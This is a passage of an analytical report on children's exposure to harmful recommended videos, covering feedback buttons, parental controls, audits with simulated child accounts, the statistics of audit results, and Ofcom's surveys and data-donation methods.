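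Any such method is also limited when the rule keeps changing. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 proof that no algorithm can guarantee that both average regret and average violations shrink to zero if constraints can change in the worst possible way from round to round. People who post pro-eating-disorder videos change their vocabulary to escape detection. These changes are not the worst case in the proof, but a service facing them should expect to give up some reward or keep paying people for new labels.

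### What "not interested" tells a feed

Children also give examples when they reject a video. Under Ofcom's Code in the UK, large, riskier services should offer children a button for this and act on their feedback. But the button has several weaknesses as a way to specify a restriction.

A child can reject a video only after seeing it, and pressing "not interested" doesn't record her reason. A 14-year-old might press it on a fasting clip because the clip upset her, because she had already seen it, or because the music was bad. A system that records all three as low reward can't distinguish the first, which she meant as a ban, from the other two.

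It is also unclear how much similar material a system should remove when a user rejects one post. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people steer their recommendations, found that "not interested" was the most common form of explicit feedback, used by 21 participants. They pressed it on one post to avoid similar ones, though one participant used it to bring more niche material into a feed that had become repetitive. Some complained that platforms responded slowly or not at all. Participants reserved blocking and reporting for material that provoked a strong reaction, so a report is probably better evidence of harm than a press of "not interested".

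Kaplan and colleagues ran the best test of whether the button changes TikTok's feed, using copied accounts. They made the copies by replaying the data that the app sends to TikTok's servers. They first checked that four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than new accounts did.

In the cooking test, the button cut the topic to 4.75% of the feed even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so pressing the button outweighed the viewing time. This took few presses. 4.75% of 400 videos is 19, so the two accounts pressed the button only nine or ten times each. A teenager could do that in one evening if she found the button, which appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

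Across cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of 15 runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five. Whether a topic returned after an account watched it again also varied by subject. The researchers counted a topic as having returned if it became significantly more common for that account than for accounts that kept skipping or rejecting it.

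| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs per topic are too few to show that betting returns less often. Letting later viewing outweigh a rejection makes sense for cooking, since people change their minds, but it works poorly for a girl trying to avoid dieting videos, because a moment of weakness counts as a change of mind. A service could instead store her rejections separately from her viewing record and lift them only when she asks. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling similarly stores permissions separately from rewards.

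A feed reset to a new account's level can still show videos that a ban would exclude. If a harmful topic made up 1.5% of such a feed, a child who watched 90 videos a day would see more than one video on that topic a day. The experiment used automated accounts that rejected every matching video over a run of 200 videos, and it did not test accounts registered to children.

### Parental controls

Parents can restrict a feed through settings as well as examples. Kaplan and colleagues did not test settings, and there is little published evidence on how they affect recommendations. In a review that appears in the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026), doctoral student Cameron Moy found nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with teenagers. The controls varied widely between platforms, and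 Moy concluded that outsiders know little about how the platforms label content or how the controls alter feeds.

Some controls may not work at all. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports a study that tested 86 child-safety features on those four services and found more than half of them broken, buried or missing. That total combines faults with different effects, since a setting that is hard to find still protects children whose parents find it, but a broken one gives parents false confidence.

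The newest controls specify where recommendations come from. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a case brought by US state attorneys general, and promised new protections for teenagers. Because of the settlement, American teenagers can now switch Instagram to a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in date order, and parents who supervise an account can make that feed the default (Hutchinson (2026), *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). No one else has this option (Bell (2026), *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*).

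A parent who chooses this setting changes only the default feed, and her daughter can still open the recommended one. Like the New York and California laws on feeds, the setting applies regardless of subject matter, so only Instagram's separate content rules would remove fasting clips posted by accounts the girl follows.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* that parents can now limit AI-generated material in a teenager's Pinterest recommendations and protect their settings with a passcode. The passcode makes the parent's choice harder to undo than Instagram's default, but how well the limit works depends on how reliably Pinterest can recognise AI-generated images.

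Some lawmakers want to make users' stated choices binding. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Minnesota law on controls for content preferences and a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre. The bill would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to show content consistent with users' stated preferences. Under such a law, a platform would have to justify showing a girl dieting videos again after she had rejected them. A court would still have to decide how many dieting videos are consistent with a rejection, and would need a rule for families who disagree, such as when a mother has blocked the videos and her daughter has asked for more.

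## Testing feeds with simulated child accounts

Outsiders can't see a service's labels, thresholds or age estimates, but they can open an account, say they are 13, and record what the service recommends. A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that a researcher or program runs to imitate a user. Researchers use these accounts to estimate how often children's feeds contain harmful videos and to test whether declaring a younger age makes any difference.

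### Setting up the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a service withholds clips about fasting from 14-year-olds. She opens two groups of accounts that differ only in declared age, which is 14 in one group and an adult age in the other.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with adult accounts aged 20 or 21. They avoided 18 to give TikTok a clear signal of which users were minors, and kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status more than generational tastes.

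In the UK, the adult accounts would also have to pass an age check, because under Ofcom's Code any account that hasn't passed one should get a child's feed. A researcher who skipped the check could wrongly conclude that a compliant platform was breaking the rules.

Each account then needs its own browser or phone and a convincing location. TikTok relies more on the user's internet address than on the country in the profile, so researchers route traffic through a server in the country they are studying. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that some of their rented servers were not in the country the supplier had named.

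A script controls what the accounts do. Studies often call the simplest script "passive scrolling", but they use the term differently. Xue and colleagues waited 10 to 20 seconds before loading the next video, while Saffari and Pierri paused for half a second to a second between scrolls. A feed that learns from watch time would probably treat the shorter pauses as a sign that the user dislikes every video.

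The program records every video in order, including those it skips. People or a model then label the videos, ideally with the receiving account hidden, and the researcher compares the share of harmful videos in the two groups. Most of these studies count a video as harmful if it breaks a platform's guidelines for some or all users, so the shares do not measure violations of any law.

### Separating age, engagement and chance

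Two accounts with the same age, location and script still get different feeds. Mosnar and colleagues ran such a pair in the United States and compared the hashtags on the videos each was shown. On average, a video from one feed shared 10% of its hashtags with a video from the other, compared with about 20% for two videos from the same feed. Researchers therefore need several identical accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance.

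Chance can greatly affect how many harmful videos a test account is shown. Xue and colleagues gave ten accounts the same age, 13, and the same script. In the median account, 2.3% of videos were labelled harmful, but in two others the shares were about 14% and about 25%. The median for the ten adult accounts was 3.4%. With only one account of each age, the researchers could have concluded either that TikTok protected children or that it targeted them.

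A researcher can measure the effect of age by changing only the declared age and repeating the comparison with many accounts. She can measure the effect of engagement by keeping the age fixed and changing what the accounts watch or like, as Kaplan and colleagues did with their copied accounts. If the child accounts watch dieting videos and the adult accounts watch football, no analysis can separate the two effects.

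A factorial design tests several influences at once by using every combination of them. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) analyses data from 12 profiles that combined three kinds of user (an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 16-year-old struggling with mental health) with two genders and two races. Comparing the two kinds of 16-year-old isolates the effect of the mental-health signal, and all 12 profiles contribute to the comparison of genders. But the design had no adult profiles, so it can't show whether the services treated children differently from adults.

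### What accounts declared as children received

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* is the widest comparison of services. The researchers opened ten accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, half with the age set to 13 and half to 18. Each account viewed 300 videos for about 20 seconds apiece. Some accounts only scrolled, while others also searched, first for words such as "football" and later for riskier ones such as "fasting".

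The table shows the share of videos that each study labelled harmful when accounts only scrolled.

| Test | Accounts per age | Declared age 13 | Declared adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin team, TikTok | 1 | 7.8% | 5.7% (age 18) |
| Dublin team, YouTube | 1 | 15% | 8.2% (age 18) |
| Xue and colleagues, TikTok in Italy | 10 | 2.3% (median) | 3.4% (just over 18) |
| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok in France | 3 | 24.5% | 22.5% (age 19) |
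| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok in Italy | 3 | 27.9% | 48.6% (age 19) |
| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok in Sweden | 3 | 23.7% | 38.4% (age 19) |

The Dublin team concluded that 13-year-olds see more harmful videos than 18-year-olds. Their evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single account. The gap on YouTube, about seven percentage points, is smaller than the spread among Xue and colleagues' ten identical child accounts on TikTok. When the YouTube accounts also searched, the gap disappeared, with harmful videos making up 8% of the child account's feed and 8.3% of the adult's. Each researcher also managed a separate set of accounts, so part of the difference could come from one researcher labelling videos more strictly than another. Some of the percentages don't match a whole number of videos out of 300, so it is unclear what sample they are based on.

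The 15% comes from a YouTube feed with the loosest parental settings, which the researchers chose when YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the child accounts. They rated almost all the harmful videos in that feed as low in severity and none as high. The low grade included parodies and stand-up comedy about sensitive subjects. On Instagram, low-severity hate speech made up 5% of what the child account saw and 1.3% of what the adult account saw.

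The team also reported that child accounts that only scrolled saw their first harmful video after about three minutes on YouTube and four on TikTok. These times add little information because they depend largely on the share of videos that are harmful. If each video lasts 20 seconds, the first harmful one should appear after a little over two minutes on average when 15% of videos are harmful, and after a little over four when 7.8% are.

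Saffari and Pierri's results are more informative because they separate harmful videos that TikTok bans for everyone from those it allows only for adults, such as sexually suggestive ones. When accounts only scrolled, adult-only videos made up 8.6% of the feed for Swedish 13-year-olds and 24.5% for Swedish 40-year-olds. In Italy the figures were 17.2% and 26.7%. Declaring a younger age therefore seemed to reduce adult-only material in those two countries. It did not reduce banned material, which reached 15.1% of the feed for Swedish 13-year-olds, the highest share in the study. A comparison of total harm between children and adults combines these two results.

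Most of the protection disappeared when the accounts searched. Saffari and Pierri entered 21 terms in the local language, such as the equivalents of "restrictive diets" and "casino". Between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, and the 13-year-old accounts received nearly as much adult-only material as the adult accounts, with no warning or block. Once the accounts went back to scrolling, the harmful share returned to about its earlier level, so the searches did not visibly change the feed during the five-day test.

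For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar and academic partners used test accounts to check whether 47 Instagram safety features for teenagers worked as Meta had described. They judged 30 to be ineffective or no longer available, nine to work with limitations, and eight to work fully. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how its tools work, and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

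Both sides could be right. One fasting clip disproves a promise that teenagers will never see any, but a count of faulty features does not measure how often teenagers see harmful posts. Meta's reply is about average exposure, which could fall even if most of the features were faulty. To settle whether the protections reduce average exposure, Meta would have to publish exposure rates for comparable teenagers with and without them.

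### What happens after a child account shows an interest

A scrolling test measures what a new user is shown, but feeds also adapt to behavior, such as a 14-year-old lingering on a fasting clip. Amnesty International tested this adaptation for *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), using 40 TikTok accounts with a declared age of 13. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, according to the summary in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*. Amnesty estimated that this was about ten times the amount shown to accounts without that interest.

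For *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty's researchers ran three accounts by hand in France, again posing as 13-year-olds, and watched the sad videos that came up. Within about 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and within 45 minutes two had shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Three accounts are too few to estimate how many French teenagers have this experience. Amnesty also had no adult accounts for comparison, but testing a rule that bars such material from children's feeds doesn't require them.

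The Dublin team's searches had no such effect. On TikTok, the share of harmful videos shown to the child account rose after the search for harmless words and fell after the search for risky ones. The account hovered over the search results for a few seconds without playing them in full, and it never watched one type of video for longer than others, so it gave the feed much weaker evidence of interest than Amnesty's accounts did.

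A fixed script tests only the behaviour that its author thought of. Le and colleagues designed AutoLike to get round this limit by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The auditor sets a goal, such as sad videos about mental health. A model scores each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the topic and how negative it is. The program then likes, watches or skips the video and receives a reward based on the next one:

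$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the goal}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the goal is a score of 1 for both topic and negativity, and the next video scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for negativity, its distance from the goal is about 0.45 and the reward is about 0.68. Over thousands of videos, the program would learn which actions bring the feed closest to the goal.

Le and colleagues couldn't run it that way in practice, because watching 1,000 videos at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. In their live tests, the program instead followed a fixed rule, liking any video whose scores were high enough and skipping the rest until it had liked at least four of the last ten. It then skipped 50 more videos to see whether the feed would keep showing similar ones.

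The feed kept supplying matching videos, and by the end of the mental-health test it had supplied about three times as many as a control account received. Aiming for sad videos on any subject made no clear difference, which suggests that TikTok's feed responds more to topics than to moods. Each test used only one account, and none was registered to a child, so AutoLike is a promising method that has so far produced little evidence about children's feeds.

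### Advertising aimed at a minor's interests

Solarova and colleagues used engagement to test Article 28(2) of the DSA, which bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so a video that a make-up brand pays an influencer to post does not count.

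The researchers ran three pairs of accounts in Germany in December 2025, one pair each for beauty, fitness and gaming. They dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because their classifier performed poorly on those videos. Each account spent a day searching for its subject and liking the videos it found. For the next ten days, it used the feed for an hour a day, watching, liking and bookmarking videos on its subject and skipping the rest. Of the 7,095 videos shown to the accounts, the classifier identified 1,346 as commercial. Its labels for the type of video matched those of human checkers about nine times in ten.

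TikTok appeared to comply with the DSA as written. The three minors saw 28 paid advertisements between them and the adults 515, and the minors' advertisements showed no consistent match with their interests. But of the 148 promotions by brands and influencers shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 for the other two minors. Most of these promotions had no label identifying them as commercial.

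Solarova and colleagues emphasise that this targeting was five to eight times stronger than the targeting of adults with paid advertisements. A more useful comparison is with the promotions that adults saw, and that difference is much smaller. Promotions matched an account's own subject more often than they did for other accounts, by 84 to 93 percentage points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults. The likely cause is that an account that likes every beauty video gets more beauty videos, including those that sell something. The experiment therefore shows that TikTok personalises commercial videos for minors along with everything else, but not that it singles minors out. Whether that should be legal depends on the definition of an advertisement, which the researchers want the EU to widen.

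### What a clean result shows

Suppose an audit finds no fasting clips at all. If the true violation rate is *p* and the recommendations are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor finds no fasting clips in 300 independent recommendations, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 1%. A child who watches 90 videos a day could therefore see nearly one fasting clip a day on a service that passed the test. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 independent recommendations with no fasting clips.

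Recommendations within one feed are not independent, because each depends on what the account did before. If a feed has settled on piano lessons, another 100 videos from it reveal little about what other children see. A standard approximation converts *k* accounts with *m* videos each into an equivalent number of independent videos:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

ρ measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. It is 0 if the account makes no difference and 1 if each account gets either only harmful videos or none. Xue and colleagues' ten child accounts imply a ρ of roughly 0.1, if the eight they did not single out were close to the median. The table uses that value.

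| Accounts | Videos each | Equivalent independent videos | Highest rate compatible with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 27% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 2% |
| 30 | 300 | 291 | 1% |

The percentages are approximate, but the pattern is reliable. Auditors gain a great deal by spreading 300 videos over 30 accounts, and almost nothing by running one account ten times longer to reach the same total.

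Saffari and Pierri checked for this problem by recalculating their margins of error for the search phase with whole accounts as the unit. The margins hardly changed. Accounts of the same age and country got similar search results, unsurprisingly, since they all typed the same words. But a test with three accounts can easily miss a rare bad feed. If two accounts in ten are like the outliers that Xue and colleagues found, a group of three will include no such account about half the time.

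Auditors can run far more accounts if each does very little. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) studied whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian. In one experiment they sent 232 automated browsers to YouTube's homepage from the capital and another 232 from a village, using each browser only once and recording its first six recommendations. If an audit of that size found no harmful videos, probably no more than about 1.3% of new users in each place would see one in their first six recommendations. Such an audit could not detect rabbit holes, though, because feeds take time to adapt. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, TikTok's feed took an average of 66 videos to start moving towards gaming. An auditor looking for both kinds of failure needs many accounts and long sessions.

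Even a very large audit can detect only the failures its test accounts trigger. These studies gave their child accounts a child's date of birth, so they tested only the protection of children who give their real age. To test the protection of children who claim to be adults, an auditor would need to register accounts with an adult's date of birth, use them as a 14-year-old would, and record how long the service takes to identify them as a child's.

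### Whether the accounts behave like children

Companies can fairly object that no teenager behaves like a script. Saffari and Pierri describe their own results as an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve, not an estimate of what real users see. But a script could also understate the problem, because an account that watches every video for the same 20 seconds never shows the particular interest in fasting clips that leads the algorithm to show a vulnerable girl more of them.

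One answer is to base the script on how real teenagers behave. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* surveyed 683 people aged 12 to 17 in China and found that 55% to 70% liked videos and 38% to 51% followed accounts. Before the feed was recorded, some of the study's test accounts liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos, such as ones about school life, and followed 30 to 50 popular creators. This makes the accounts' starting point more realistic. But the accounts did not like or follow anything during recording, and a survey of how many teenagers like videos doesn't show which videos any one of them would like.

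The same study found that the apps' Youth Mode blocked every harmful video, but only 30% to 41% of the teenagers used it. A test run only in Youth Mode would have given these apps a perfect score while missing what most teenagers see. Auditors can use records donated by real users to learn which settings and habits are common, then build those into their scripts.

Researchers can control how test accounts behave, which is an advantage over studying real users. If identical accounts differ only in declared age, any consistent difference between their feeds must come from that age or from how the feed uses it. The accounts' artificial behaviour is therefore a strong objection to a claim such as "15% of what 13-year-olds see is harmful", but a weaker objection to a claim that declaring an age of 13 changed the feed.

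### Whether the platform notices

Services try to remove automated accounts, and those that remain may not get a normal feed. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their test and 15 more after it. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers abandoned testing there. Saffari and Pierri did collect data with Italian accounts, which had the highest share of harmful videos at every age. They argue that this reflects the videos TikTok serves in Italy, especially sexually suggestive ones. But their accounts connected through rerouted addresses, and they did not measure whether TikTok treated such traffic differently.

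Mosnar and colleagues checked whether TikTok had recorded their test accounts' actions by requesting the accounts' data, as European data-protection law allows users to do. The viewing records were almost exactly right, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used through TikTok's website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. A study that tests the effect of likes through the website may therefore be relying on likes that TikTok never registered.

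Using the app on a real phone, as Le and colleagues did, avoids that fault. They also used each new account for two to four days before the test, until TikTok began showing it advertisements, which they took as a sign that TikTok considered the user real. This takes much more work per account, which makes it harder to run the many accounts an audit needs. A sensible compromise would be to run most accounts in browsers and a few on phones, and check whether the results agree.

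### Whether the labels are right

Labelling errors do more than make a rate too high or too low. They also hide differences between groups. If a classifier flags a share *t* of harmful videos and a share *f* of harmless ones, and makes errors equally often for both groups, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (t - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

In Saffari and Pierri's validation test, the model caught 52% of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest, so *t* − *f* is 0.40. A true gap of ten percentage points between children and adults would therefore appear as four points.

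This may explain Xue and colleagues' main result, that GPT-4o's labels showed almost no difference between child and adult accounts. But when people labelled 50 videos from each group, half of them from searches, they judged 15 harmful for the child accounts and 26 for the adult accounts. If the videos were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to think that TikTok was filtering by age and that the automatic labels were too inaccurate to detect it.

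Correcting for known errors helps, but it can change the conclusion. When Saffari and Pierri corrected their overall rates for the model's errors in each country, the French rate for 40-year-olds rose to about 49%, overtaking Italy's at about 38%. Italy's rate stayed highest at the younger ages.

False alarms inflate estimates more when harmful videos are rare. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports that 6.11% of 186,727 videos were harmful, using a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos in tests. The classifier's other test results imply that it caught about 92% of harmful ones. If it made errors at the same rates in the feeds, and nobody removed the false alarms, only about 3% of the videos were harmful.

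The best defence is to have people label a random sample from each group without knowing the age given on the account, and to publish the results by category. Disputes over parody and stand-up comedy then wouldn't affect the figure for fasting clips. But labelling can't resolve disagreement about what counts as harm. The Dublin team notes that adults did all its labelling and that teenagers might have judged the same videos differently.

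### How soon the findings expire

Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat two earlier TikTok audits. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other team's link to its code did not work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. One of the original scripts followed a sports event that had ended long before. TikTok had also changed, with advertisements now making up about one item in four and livestreams one in 20, and the layout of its web pages changed several times during the work.

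Several earlier findings no longer held in tests run in early 2025. Earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new tests watch time did. One study had found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but watching it four times now had a strong effect. The average similarity between the feeds of two identical accounts had also fallen from 35% to about 10%.

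These changes don't prove that TikTok altered its algorithm. The missing likes and follows could explain part of the first result, and the accounts in one of the original studies had accidentally watched the videos of interest for less time than those in the other studies. The apparent effect of location also depended on the measure of similarity. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in different countries mostly had far less in common than accounts in the same country. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared one hashtag, similarity was about 65% between accounts in different countries and 80% to 90% between accounts in the same country. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the data could have reported either a very large effect of location or a moderate one.

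Researchers would solve the problems they create themselves by publishing their code and the list of recommended videos, and by announcing their planned measure in advance. Only repeated tests, however, can account for changes to the platform. The Chinese researchers collected data for six months, during which the authorities launched a crackdown and the share of harmful videos fell by more than 75%. If they had stopped after the first few weeks, they would have reported a share at least four times as high as the one in teenagers' feeds by the end.

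## Measuring what real children are shown

Test accounts can show that a feed recommends fasting clips to someone registered as 14, but not how many real 14-year-olds see them. For that, researchers need evidence from children themselves.

| Method | What researchers get | What they can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Children's memories of recent weeks | How many children say they saw harmful material, on any service and by any route | Nobody can check what a child saw or count it exactly |
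| Donated viewing history | A list of the videos an account played | How often restricted videos appeared, and in what order | Only volunteers take part |
| Platform study | Feed records linked to a child's answers | Whether children who feel worse get different feeds | The company decides what to study and publish |

### What Ofcom asked

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two surveys of UK children aged 11 to 17. In March and April 2025, before the children's duties took effect, 1,396 children answered questions about harmful content, and 1,625 did so in November and December, about four months after the duties took effect. According to Ofcom's technical report, *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, the research company recruited the children through parents who belonged to online survey panels, and both parent and child had to consent.

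Ofcom showed the children a list of 18 to 20 kinds of material and asked which they had seen or heard online in the last four weeks. The list described the UK's primary priority and priority categories in simpler words. In the later survey, 73% of the children had come across at least one kind, compared with 70% in the earlier one. In the later survey, 31% had come across primary priority content, which services must keep from children altogether, compared with 30% in the earlier one. Eating disorder material was the most common kind, at 23%.

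Some items on the list were broader than the headline suggests. Bullying, which 62% reported, included deliberately spoiling an online game and leaving people out of chats. The eating disorder category included people showing extreme exercise, even if they didn't encourage it. A child could therefore be among the 73% without any feed having recommended anything harmful. But a girl who took a fasting clip for ordinary fitness advice would probably not have reported it.

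Ofcom also asked each child about one incident in more detail. Only 35% said it had happened while they were scrolling their feed, though this was still the most common route. On TikTok, the feed accounted for 57% of incidents. Across all services, another 21% of children had seen the material in comments, 13% in an online game and 10% in a group chat, while 1% had searched for it.

### Why TikTok comes first

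Of the children who had seen harmful content, 53% named TikTok as a place where they saw it, 36% named YouTube and 34% Instagram. Children could name several services. These figures depend on how many children use each service as well as on how risky it is:

$$\text{share naming a service} = \frac{\text{share of children who use it} \times \text{share of its users who saw harm there}}{\text{share of children who saw harm anywhere}}$$

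Ofcom published enough to compare TikTok with X. The last two columns follow from the formula, and TikTok's 53% matches the published figure.

| Service | Children who use it | Users who saw harm there | All children who saw harm there | Exposed children who would name it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 65% | 60% | 39% | 53% |
| X | 14% | 61% | 9% | 12% |

Users of X and TikTok were equally likely to report harmful content, but more than four times as many children would name TikTok as the place they saw it, because more children use it. A regulator who wants to reach the most children should therefore start with TikTok, but these figures give a parent choosing between the two no reason to prefer X.

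A chart from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, shows that TikTok's share had risen by nine percentage points since the first survey. More children were using TikTok by then, but that doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share of TikTok users who reported harmful content also grew.

The share of users who see harmful material still doesn't account for how long they spend on a service. Children who spend two hours a day have more chances to see such material than those who spend ten minutes. In a survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a UK suicide-prevention charity, the research company Revealing Reality (2025) reduced this problem by comparing children who spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on each service. In the past week, 31% of these TikTok users had seen high-risk material about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, compared with 29% on X, 13% on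 Instagram, 11% on YouTube and 5% on Snapchat.

That makes it harder to attribute TikTok's position to heavy use, but children who are already struggling may prefer TikTok. In the same survey, 68% of children with low wellbeing had seen such material, compared with 20% of those with high wellbeing.

### What changed after the duties began

The rise from 70% to 73% could easily be chance, because with samples of this size a change from about 70% has to be at least 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. Ofcom also left 27 children out of the later figures because the only harmful material they had seen was about depression or body stigma, which the first survey had not covered. In the first survey, such children were counted as having seen nothing harmful. Counting the 27 the same way would lower the 73% to about 72%.

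After that correction, sampling error could hide a real fall of one or two percentage points, but not a large one. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the share of children who saw any harmful content did not drop sharply in the first few months.

Ofcom reached a similar conclusion over a longer period. The Online Safety Act requires it to report on content harmful to children at least every three years, and it published the first of these reports, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. The share of children who encountered such content did not change significantly in the first nine months the duties were in force, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe, and it identified personalised feeds as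 a common route to several kinds of harmful content.

The figures stayed stable for nine months, which makes it less likely that companies just needed a little more time. Some changes did come later, such as Meta's promise in May 2026 to extend Instagram's film-style content settings to teenagers on Facebook.

None of this shows what would have happened without the law. Exposure might have risen to 80%, in which case a flat result would be a success. The two surveys also took place at different times of year, and news can affect what children see. A 17-year-old boy told Ofcom that he came across footage of the American activist Charlie Kirk being shot, and later saw it again in his TikTok feed. A few such widely shared videos could raise exposure in one period even if every service's filters had improved. Researchers could allow for some of this by asking the same questions, at the same times,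 in a similar country without such duties.

Publicity could also distort the survey's trends. Months of news about online harm might make children more likely to recognise and remember a clip about dieting, which would lead the survey to understate any improvement. Ofcom argues that trends are reliable because children probably interpret the questions the same way each time, but that is more plausible for pornography than for dieting content.

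The comparison is even weaker evidence of whether a particular company complied. The UK duties concern the design of a company's systems, while the 73% combines feeds, games and private chats on many services. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) treats the lack of improvement as a sign that services had not changed enough, but says it is not an assessment of their compliance. TikTok and YouTube maintain that their feeds are already safe for children. The survey can't settle that, because a child's memory of a harmful video doesn't show whether the service had labelled it or recognised her account as a child's.

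Ofcom's survey also cannot show whether filters work better than penalties, because Ofcom did not ask which services used filters and which used penalties. The survey is a weak test of any restriction on feeds, because about two thirds of the incidents the children described would still have happened if a filter had removed every harmful video from every feed.

### Viewing histories donated by users

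Data donation relies on records instead of memory. A 14-year-old could use her legal right to get a copy of her TikTok data, delete anything she wanted to keep private, and give researchers the list of videos she had watched. The researchers would look up and label each video to work out how much of what she watched was restricted content. The lists may be trustworthy, since Mosnar and colleagues found few errors in the ones they requested for their test accounts.

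Donated histories reflect how children really behave, which test accounts can only imitate. They could show whether a child saw dieting videos one after another or spread over a month, and whether a few children received most of them. Researchers could also combine the histories with a questionnaire about age and wellbeing without the company's cooperation.

Some videos in a child's watch history will have disappeared by the time researchers look for them. If moderators removed a clip because it promoted fasting, the history might contain only a dead link, so the worst videos are the most likely to be missing. The history may also not show whether the feed recommended a video or a friend sent it.

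The volume of data is also a problem. If 1,000 children each watched 90 videos a day for four weeks, they would donate about 2.5 million views. Labelling them at a minute each would take 42,000 hours. Researchers could label a random sample of 10,000, but if one view in 2,000 were restricted, they would expect to find only five. Using a classifier instead would produce the false alarms that are common with rare categories.

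Selection bias is probably the most serious weakness of data donation. Suppose that harmful videos make up 10% of the feed for one child in ten and 1% for everyone else, an average of 1.9%. If the children with the worst feeds are half as likely to donate, researchers will measure about 1.5%. A girl who watches fasting clips in secret has good reason not to hand over her history, especially if a parent has to approve the donation and might ask to see it.

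Ofcom had trouble getting parents to opt in even to a questionnaire when it tried surveying younger children in primary schools. Its sample was 190 children aged 8 to 11, more than half from a single year group, and it treats the results as indicative only. Donating a viewing history is much more demanding for a family than answering questions, and the history may reveal a child's sexuality, health or religion. Parental consent is therefore not enough. The child should also be able to see what she is sharing, remove parts of it, and refuse without explaining why.

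Ofcom has used a related method, installing monitoring software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, again recruited through their parents. Over 28 days, the software recorded which services the children opened and for how long, but not which videos they watched. On average, the children spent 3 hours 36 minutes a day online, including 1 hour 59 minutes on social media and video services. The quarter who spent the most time online averaged 6 hours 28 minutes a day, about seven times as long as the quarter who spent the least. If harmful videos appeared at the same hourly rate for everyone, the heaviest users would see about seven times as many. To measure that rate, Ofcom would need the videos themselves.

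### Linking answers to feeds inside Meta

A platform already has its users' viewing records and can ask them how they feel. Meta did this in an internal survey on body image, which Reuters revealed in October 2025. Its researchers manually reviewed samples of what the 1,149 teenagers surveyed had seen on Instagram.

The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much body-focused material as the other teenagers, and more of what Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. Altogether, sensitive posts made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle.

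Body-focused and related posts made up about 4.7% of what the whole sample saw, but that average hides differences between teenagers. If everyone saw the same number of posts, the 223 teenagers, who were 19% of the sample, received 43% of that material.

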